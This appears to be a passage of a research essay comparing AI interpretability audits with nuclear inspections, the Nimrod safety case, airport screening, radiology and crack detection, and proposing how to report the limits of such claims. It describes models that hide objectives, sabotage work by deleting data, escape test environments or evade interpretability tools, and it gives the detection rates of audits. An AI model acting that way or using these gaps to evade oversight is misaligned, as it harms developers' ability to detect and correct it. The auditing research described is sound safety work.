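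Some direct evidence suggests that the public record is too favourable. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their finding concerns monitoring rather than interpretability, but Anthropic decides what to disclose about both. The company now says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what to report and when.

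Generalising from one company is also hard. Google DeepMind's team explained Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour with the shutdown script without studying the model's internals, and OpenAI's disclosure about the escape from its test environment concerned what its models did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) compares the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four took part, so rival companies will sometimes share information with the same outside reviewer. In a similar exercise, a reviewer could ask each company for every internal finding it had considered before a release, including the ones that changed nothing.

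## Partial inspection in other safety and security fields

The record of released AI models covers only a few years and comes mostly from one company. Inspectors in other safety and security fields have been at work for decades, and sometimes a war, an air crash or an undercover test has revealed what they had missed.

### The nuclear sites Iraq declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully. In Iraq before 1991, its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors did not check most of the other buildings. According to an interview from PNNL, a US government laboratory, the visits came every April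 and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for something else in between.

In December 1990, with Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait, a British MP asked the government about these inspections. The minister Douglas Hogg replied that IAEA inspectors had just been to Iraq and had concluded that all material under safeguards could be accounted for (Hansard, 1990). That was probably true, but the safeguards covered only the material Iraq had declared.

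After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq. In July 1991 Iraq admitted that it had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium and had worked on three ways of enriching uranium, the process that can make it usable in a bomb. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, counts thirty sites with nuclear activities, only one of which Iraq had declared. Even the declared material was less safe than Hogg's answer suggested. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq later admitted that it had planned to divert its highly enriched uranium after the November 1990 inspection.

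The programme had gone undetected for a decade. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, blames a general belief that countries would keep their promises, which meant inspectors only verified what each country declared. The old system checked whether a declaration was correct but assumed it was complete (IAEA Bulletin, 1999). Better measurements at Tuwaitha would not have helped, because inspectors had limited access.

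The main fix was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that countries can choose to sign. It gives inspectors short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site, information about a country's whole fuel cycle from mine to waste, and the right to take environmental samples in more places. Baute thinks the IAEA would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha if it had had such powers.

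The IAEA also words its conclusions to match what it could check. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 countries. For 92 others with full safeguards agreements, it concluded only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It drew no conclusion for 15 countries whose agreements contained an outdated exemption. The following year, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), it could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. Someone who knows the standard wording can tell how much the inspectors could check. Hogg's answer contained the same limit, but few people listening would have noticed it.

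The early failure may also have made later, better inspections harder to believe. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and nothing discovered since has contradicted that. Baute complains that some people still cited the weak safeguards of the 1980s as proof that the IAEA couldn't give credible assurance, and that many policymakers preferred alarming claims on television to the IAEA's dull technical reports.

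### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Between 2001 and 2005, three organisations worked on a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team completed the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the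 hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was in both.

BAE deliberately didn't tell the ministry how much it had left unfinished. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

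The people assessing the Nimrod's safety could examine the aircraft that carried the dangerous pipe, and they had listed the hazard themselves. But they had paperwork instead of analysis, and it reassured both the ministry's team and QinetiQ. The crews had no chance to correct it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed.

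Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases as "paper safety". He found that auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but seldom whether the analysis was any good. The people writing the safety cases set out to argue that an aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for ways it might not be. He also repeated the engineer Tim Kelly's warning about the "illusion of pictures", in which a complicated coloured diagram of an argument makes both its makers and its viewers overconfident. An attribution graph could easily have the same effect.

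Haddon-Cave (2009) reports in *Nimrod Review* that the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and agreed to set up an independent airworthiness authority. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter, involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the ministry has since rejected risk cases.

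Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, but Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the name and too little of the method. Engineers traditionally begin a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system retires. Under most proposals for AI, developers would start when the model is finished and argue that it is safe to release because they can't find anything wrong with it. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. Feakins and colleagues warn that such work could inadvertently become paper safety.

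Critics point out that an aeroplane is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. This is a fair criticism, but AI developers may find it hard to act on. An engineer can explain why a pipe is where it is, but training sets a model's weights, and nobody can explain why most of them have the values they do. Good interpretability could supply some of these explanations, but until it does, developers will have to rely heavily on tests.

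An earlier work, *Ethical Assurance* (2021), uses the Nimrod to question a similar written case for data-driven technology. It leaves open how much safety cases contribute to safety, even in industries that already use them.

### Airport screening in 2015

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs or oversees passenger screening at 450 airports, according to DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015). The screening covers almost every passenger. Passengers can see the queue, the scanners and the uniforms, but not how often a weapon gets through.

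Airport screeners failed 67 of 70 undercover tests in which government staff posed as passengers, according to an ABC News report relayed by Common Dreams (2015). One tester set off an alarm, and the screener who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

The screeners had therefore caught 3 of 70 testers, or about 4%. The sample is small, but the true detection rate against testers like these was probably below 12%. By the formula for a search that finds nothing, a search that covered everything with a 4% detection rate would lower a 10% suspicion only to 9.6%.

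Ordinary smugglers would probably get fewer weapons through than the testers did. According to Good Morning America, former TSA head John Pistole called the testers "super terrorists" because they knew exactly how screening worked. Screening may also deter people from trying to bring a weapon, which tests like these can't measure.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, John Roth (2015), told a Senate committee that his office had run a series of covert tests and published more than 115 reports on the TSA since 2004. So officials had measured the error rate of airport screening, but passengers could see only the procedure and had no figures to judge it by.

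After the 67 failures, the homeland security secretary reassigned the TSA's chief and ordered a review and immediate improvements. In September, The Washington Times (2015) reported that covert tests at eight airports had gone badly. It didn't say when those tests took place, and they may have included the 70 the press already knew about. The report therefore doesn't show whether the improvements worked. In November, Roth (2015) told a House committee that equipment, procedures and staff had all failed, and that the results were consistent at every airport.

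Because Roth's team tested the whole checkpoint, it found that the pat-down failed on the man with the fake bomb even though the alarm had worked. A developer that tests only its probe could miss a similar failure of the whole system, in which the probe flags a dangerous action but a reviewer accepts the model's excuse for it.

### Radiologists who missed a gorilla

In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. They had added a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

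Doctors also miss real medical problems. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient in whom surgeons left a 15 cm piece of catheter. It stayed there for 12 years, although doctors had several chances to spot it on X-rays and CT scans. Radiologists may also stop searching once they find one lesion, and so miss another in the same image. A patient whose doctor has found one problem may well assume that the doctor would have mentioned any others.

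Radiologists' findings depend heavily on what they are looking for. In one study that Hults and colleagues review, specialists reading brain scans in the routine way missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients, a detection rate of 65%. Two specialists who knew which kind of lesion to look for missed them in only four or five of the same patients on average, a rate of about 93%. All 60 patients had lesions, so the comparison can't show whether knowing what to look for also caused false alarms.

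Experience doesn't reliably solve the problem. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in fingerprints. They regard this as a sign of skill, because experts have learned to filter out what doesn't matter to the task. A gun does matter to a police officer's task, and in a simulated traffic stop, a third of experienced officers missed one on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees.

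Hults and colleagues caution that most of the medical studies can't distinguish this kind of blindness from other reasons for missing something. They suggest that if it does cause medical errors, extra training may not help much, and hospitals would need a further review by people with different expectations. Medicine has had no single reform like the Additional Protocol.

Interpretability researchers also focus on what they expect to find. In the earlier example of the coding model, a team that found the circuit triggered by the year 2024 might stop there and miss a second trigger. An easy precaution would be to ask another team to describe whatever seems odd, without telling them about the first circuit.

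### Cracks and sealed containers

Partial inspection can work very well. Aircraft engineers accept that their inspectors will miss some cracks, and they measure how many.

They use non-destructive testing, which means examining a part without damaging it, for example with ultrasound. To find out how good a method is, engineers collect test pieces with cracks of known length, mix them with sound pieces, and have inspectors examine them all without knowing which is which. From the results they estimate the probability of detection (POD) for a crack of length a, often with a curve of the form

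ln(POD ÷ (1 − POD)) = α + β ln a

where α and β are numbers that they fit to the data. They can then say, with 95% confidence, how long a crack has to be for inspectors to find at least 90% of such cracks. A simpler test uses 29 cracks of about the same length. If inspectors could find only 90% of them, the chance of their finding all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that they find more than 90%.

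Engineers then assume that each critical part already contains a crack just short enough to escape inspection, and calculate how long it would take to become dangerous. Suppose that takes 6,000 flights. Inspecting the part every 1,500 flights gives at least three chances to find the crack first. If each inspection has a 90% chance of finding it, the probability that all three miss it is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. That assumes the misses are independent, which they may not be if the crack is in a spot that is hard to inspect.

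Inspectors don't have to check every piece of metal, because stress calculations and past failures show where cracks tend to start, and inspection doesn't change where the cracks are. Engineers know how much of the metal they have covered, and they measure inspectors' error rate on test pieces. The method can fail if inspectors do worse in a workshop than they did on the test pieces. In 1989 a disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines jet broke apart because of a fatigue crack that inspectors had missed, and more than 110 people died in the crash at Sioux City. Investigators blamed the airline for not allowing enough for human limitations.

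Random sampling can also make a partial inspection sound. Imagine a store of 100 sealed containers of uranium, from which a thief would have to empty five to make a bomb. An inspector who wants at most a probability m of missing the theft should open about

n = N × (1 − m^(1/r))

containers, where N is the total and r is the number the thief must empty. With m at 10%, n is 37. Checking the arithmetic exactly, 37 containers chosen at random give a 91% chance of catching the theft. The inspector leaves 63 containers closed and can still be fairly confident, as long as the instruments can recognise an empty one.

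If one container held enough material for a bomb, opening 37 of 100 would give only a 37% chance of catching the theft. The result also depends on having a complete list of containers. This kind of accounting works well for declared material, but it couldn't have found the uranium that Iraq didn't declare.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

| Inspection | Could inspectors look everywhere? | Could they recognise the danger? | Did they know how much they missed? | Did the danger hide? |
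|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | No | Usually, where they had access | Not outside the declared sites | Yes |
| Nimrod | Yes | Yes | No, though BAE knew its work was unfinished | No |
| Airports | Nearly | Seldom, against expert testers | Officials did, passengers didn't | Yes |
| Radiology | Yes, within the scan | Usually, if they expected it | Only from special studies | No |
| Cracks in metal | Where cracks were likely | Usually, above a known length | Yes | No |
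| A developer studying its own model | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Possibly |

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors at Tuwaitha in Iraq could recognize a fuel rod but had no access to most of the site. AI developers have almost the opposite problem. Anthropic can record any activation in Claude on any input, but its researchers often can't tell what the activations mean. A developer therefore needs better instruments more than wider access. A regulator who sees only what the company reports is in much the same position as the inspectors and needs access first.

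One part of the Iraq inspections is closer to the problem an AI developer faces. In May 1991 the first team with the new powers visited Tarmiya, a site Iraq described as a transformer factory. The inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets, neither of which made sense for such a factory, but they couldn't determine the site's purpose. Americans who had worked on electromagnetic enrichment during the Second World War then studied the team's photographs, and with the help of new intelligence the inspectors identified the site as an enrichment plant. Interpretability researchers can look for a similar mismatch between what a part of a model supposedly does and what it is connected to. But they can't consult anyone with comparable experience, because nobody has yet taken apart a model known to have learned by itself to scheme against its developers.

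These fields also differ from interpretability in how dangers stay hidden. Iraqi staff hid evidence from inspectors by burning records, further wrecking bombed buildings and driving equipment away in convoys. A model can't remove its activations before researchers read them, and researchers can rerun the same input as often as they like. They can also monitor ordinary use, which is a little like the surprise visit that caught one of the convoys. But unlike a crack in an aircraft engine, a model may learn to evade interpretability tools if developers train it against them.

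Random sampling helps less with a model than with a store of uranium, because an empty container is suspicious on its own, whereas a dangerous plan could depend on many features that each look harmless. Inspectors who checked a random 37% of the features might see several parts of the plan without recognising them.

Models with planted faults are the closest thing researchers have to the engineers' test pieces. But engineers can use a crack's length to predict whether they will miss it, and a law of crack growth to decide how long they can wait before inspecting again. Faults in models have no obvious equivalent of length and no such law. Engineers would also repeat their measurements on a new alloy before relying on them. By the same standard, AI developers would have to repeat theirs for each new model, and they replace their models every few months.

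## How to state the limits of an interpretability claim

Unlike aircraft engineers and nuclear inspectors, interpretability researchers have no standard way of saying how much they could have missed. Several groups have proposed rules for reporting results, and the rules overlap a good deal.

### What a report should contain

The simplest rule is to state how much of the model the search examined. If researchers searched only the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores, Barez and colleagues recommend that they report finding no deception circuit in that part, not that the model has none. An attribution score estimates how much a part of the model contributed to the output. Readers can then see that the search left out most of the model, and can ask whether a high score was a good reason to examine those parts.

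The report should also name the inputs, because the scores depend on them. A circuit that works only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 would contribute little on prompts from 2023, so it would score low and the search would skip it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists hand-picked examples among the field's common pitfalls. It recommends testing explanations on random samples or on all the data, and reporting the cases where they fail. If a circuit explains the model's behavior on 180 of 200 prompts, a developer who wants to use it as an alarm will learn more from the 20 it doesn't explain.

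Random baselines show whether a good score is meaningful. Barez and colleagues suggest removing the supposed circuit, then removing the same number of randomly chosen parts and comparing the damage. If removing the circuit reduces the behaviour by 40% and removing random parts reduces it by 35%, the test gives little evidence that the circuit is specifically responsible for the behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that still fits the evidence. In the tiny network where parts A and B each copy the input, someone who has only switched off B should write that A is enough to produce the output and that B might be too. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers who claim to have found a cause to list the claim's assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For example,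 researchers who copy activations from one run of a model into another usually assume that this doesn't switch on a normally dormant pathway.

Lin and Liu looked for such lists in ten papers and found no section devoted to them. They picked the papers deliberately, so the count doesn't show how common the omission is. They also report no such section in another 30 papers, but this adds little because the coders worked from titles and abstracts.

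Finally, the report should say which decision the finding may support. A result can be good enough for choosing which prompts to test next but far too weak for approving a release. Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic analysis should never count as sufficient evidence by itself and needs behavioural and adversarial tests alongside it.

### One sentence, revised three times

Suppose a developer writes in a draft report, "We looked inside the model and it has no deception circuit." The developer could revise this claim in three steps.

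1. **Say what the search covered.** "We found no deception circuit among the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores on 500 prompts about business negotiations."
2. **Say how well the search works.** "The same search found 12 of 20 deception circuits that colleagues had planted in copies of the model, and raised a false alarm on one of 20 clean copies."
3. **Say what follows.** "We have lowered our estimate of the risk from 10% to about 4.5%, and we will still run every behavioural test."

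The 4.5% comes from Bayes' rule. If the model has a deception circuit, the search misses it 40% of the time (8 of 20). If the model has none, the search correctly finds nothing 95% of the time (19 of 20). So the chance that a circuit remains after the search finds nothing is

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045

The final version isn't catchy, but readers can dispute its assumptions. Someone who thinks real deception is harder to find than planted deception can substitute a lower detection rate and get a different answer.

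### Searching for planted faults

The second revision is the hardest to write honestly, because the developer needs a detection rate. The best way to get one is an auditing game, in which one team trains a fault into a model and another team searches for it without knowing what it is. The first team knows what the fault is, so it can count hits and misses.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test in 2025. They trained a model to exploit the biases of its reward model and to conceal this, then gave four teams three days to investigate. Three teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). They had the model's weights and training data, and used methods including sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it. With only four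 teams, the 75% success rate is uncertain: the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams were also looking for the same fault.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of runs. A system that ran many agents and pooled their findings solved it 42% of the time. Yet only four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). So either the agents tended to fail together or the pooling failed to pick out some of the right answers. Anthropic did find that single agents fixated on their early hypotheses.

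AuditBench is a much broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in an open Llama model. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which produced 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, and didn't examine the suspect model's internals. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made the agent slightly worse on the models with the stronger training against confessing.

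Single cases were more encouraging. On one model that was biased against AI regulation, an autoencoder raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, though three other tools did better. A technique meant to make models more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

### From "we looked" to a rate

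The earlier formula for a search that finds nothing depended on q, the chance that the mechanism lies in the part searched, and d, the chance that the tools detect it if it is there. For real models, q is a guess. Planting faults in a model and running the whole audit on it measures q and d together, because the auditors find a fault only if they look in the right place and recognise what is there. The developer can therefore replace qd with the measured rate at which the audit finds planted faults.

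On the easiest type of AuditBench model, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. If an audit with that detection rate and no false alarms found nothing, a 10% suspicion would fall to 5.1%. On the hardest type, the rate was 22.2%, and the suspicion would fall only to 8.0%.

In AuditBench, the agent always made ten guesses and never reported finding nothing. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a fair way to compare tools, but a developer also needs to know how often an audit would report a problem in a sound model.

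A smaller test at Anthropic did include benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An auditor who didn't know which was which had two hours to run a lighter version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for all three saboteurs and below 50% for both benign models. This audit tests behaviour, but researchers could test an interpretability tool the same way.

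The auditing software exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but their average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models, and it didn't identify them as saboteurs in its overall summary. The auditor caught them by reading the worst transcripts. This is a good argument for reporting failed cases, because a report that gave only averages over about 2,100 transcripts would have made two models that were sabotaging their developer look benign.

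Three models is also a small sample. An auditor who catches only 37% of such models would catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³).

### Why the rate may not carry over

A detection rate applies to faults like the ones in the test. In AuditBench, the rate more than halved when the researchers changed how they planted and concealed the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type of planted fault is most like one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one type could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

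Planted faults are probably easier to find than faults that emerge from ordinary training. Training a model on one narrow behaviour seems to change a small and fairly readable part of it, whereas ordinary training may spread a fault more widely. Auditors in an auditing game also know there is probably something to find, and radiologists do much better when they know what kind of lesion to look for. Treutlein and colleagues note that they hadn't trained their saboteur models to hide their sabotage or recognise tests. Anthropic developed its auditing agents partly on the game it used to score them.

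The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because natural faults may be easier to find than those in AuditBench. The AuditBench models were specially trained not to confess, which may not be true of a model with a natural fault, and some natural faults show up in ordinary conversation.

Deception is the hardest case because even the labels are uncertain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, which are ones they can confidently label deceptive or honest. When a model says something false, it may be lying, mistaken or playing a part. If researchers can't tell which, they can't count how many cases of deception the detector caught.

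A developer should therefore report separate rates for each type of planted fault, including the worst, and describe how the team planted them. The same applies to new methods. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a promising method that brings hidden behaviours to the surface by retraining a model in a restricted way on a small, fixed set of examples, without needing to know what triggers the behaviour. The paper's conclusion claims about as much as is justified, beginning with the words "In controlled settings" and saying that the method still needs comparison with others.

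### How insiders hedge

Interpretability researchers often qualify their own work, in different ways. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind lowers expectations for the whole field. Soon after Amodei's essay on an MRI for AI, Nanda wrote that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more intelligent than people. Nanda had once believed that interpretability could, but now considered it worth having as one imperfect layer of defence among several, partly because it may catch things that other methods miss. Nanda also acknowledged that forecasts about future research are highly uncertain and that large numbers of AI researchers might change the outlook.

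Anthropic's interpretability team attaches a notice to its informal reports. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. This is honest and useful to other researchers, who know how much to trust such remarks. But the notice applies equally to every result on the page, so readers can't tell from it which ones are shaky.

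The figures further down the page are more helpful because they show what the new method is good for. The June 2026 update describes an autoencoder that summarises a whole turn of conversation at once. A language model judge preferred its features to the usual kind 77% of the time as a full description of a turn. But when the features were used to pick out one turn from ten, the new kind scored 74% and the old kind 95%.

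Google DeepMind's team has given up on complete reverse-engineering and uses practical tasks to check its own beliefs. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues write that researchers easily fool themselves, so they should choose a task with a measurable result and ask in advance whether success would change their minds. The task could be to extract a planted goal or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone.

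Practical tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss a model that lies strategically. Testing on practical tasks still seems the best of these three habits because, unlike a disclaimer, a task can show that a claim is wrong.

### Whether caveats reach the public

Most people who read about a finding will do so in the news, so a caveat in the paper may never reach them. There does not seem to be a study of this for interpretability, but there is good evidence from health research.

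In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. About a third of the press releases exaggerated claims about cause and effect. When a press release did this, 81% of the news stories made a similar exaggeration, compared with 18% when it didn't. Exaggerated press releases got little or no additional coverage. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but journalists rely on press releases, and the gap is very large.

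In a trial published in 2019, Rachel Adams and colleagues worked with nine press offices on 312 press releases, adding explicit warnings about inferring causes from correlations to some of them. About 20% of news stories carried such a warning when the press release had one, and almost none did otherwise. The warnings didn't appear to reduce coverage. These comparisons are also correlational, because press officers began adding warnings to releases in the control group, which weakened the randomised comparison.

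So caveats do some good and have little downside, but four out of five stories left them out. A company that wants the public to know the limits of a result should put them in the main claim, where a journalist can't easily drop them. The title of Treutlein and colleagues' report does this with the word "overt". Anthropic didn't do this when it announced its auditing agents on social media. It wrote that the agent "wins 42% of the time" and left out the caveat, given in its longer summary, that the 42% came from pooling many runs and that the success rate under realistic conditions was 13%.

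### Legal cover and too much caution

Caveats can serve mainly to protect the company. If a model that passed an internal search later causes harm, the developer can point to a sentence on page 90 that said the search was incomplete. Warnings in a prospectus partly serve the same purpose. US securities law offers a useful standard for such warnings. Since 1995 it has protected many corporate forecasts that come with "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts have generally refused to count boilerplate.

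Readers can judge a caveat about an interpretability claim by asking whether it would have been the same whatever the researchers had found. "Our methods have limitations" would fit any result, whereas "Our search missed eight of the 20 planted circuits" depends on what the researchers found and gives critics something to hold the company to. Even an informative caveat is useless if the company ignores it. If a report says that a finding can't justify skipping a test and the developer skips it anyway, the caveat only makes the developer look careful.

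Too much hedging hides useful results. In the invented example, the search justified lowering the estimated risk from 10% to about 4.5%. If the developer had written only that no conclusions were possible, a reader who trusted that statement would have stayed at 10%, more than twice the justified figure. The reader might then oppose a reasonable release, or see no point in funding such searches. Hedging every finding equally also makes strong findings look weak. The experiment that made Haiku answer "Sacramento", for example, deserves more confidence than a label on a single feature.

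Lan and colleagues believe that hospitals and other cautious users already neglect good interpretability findings because nobody can certify them. If so, clear reporting would help interpretability researchers as well as their critics. But Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. Reporting rules will help only if someone outside the team that made a claim reads the report, reruns some of the tests and is free to say that the claim is too strong.
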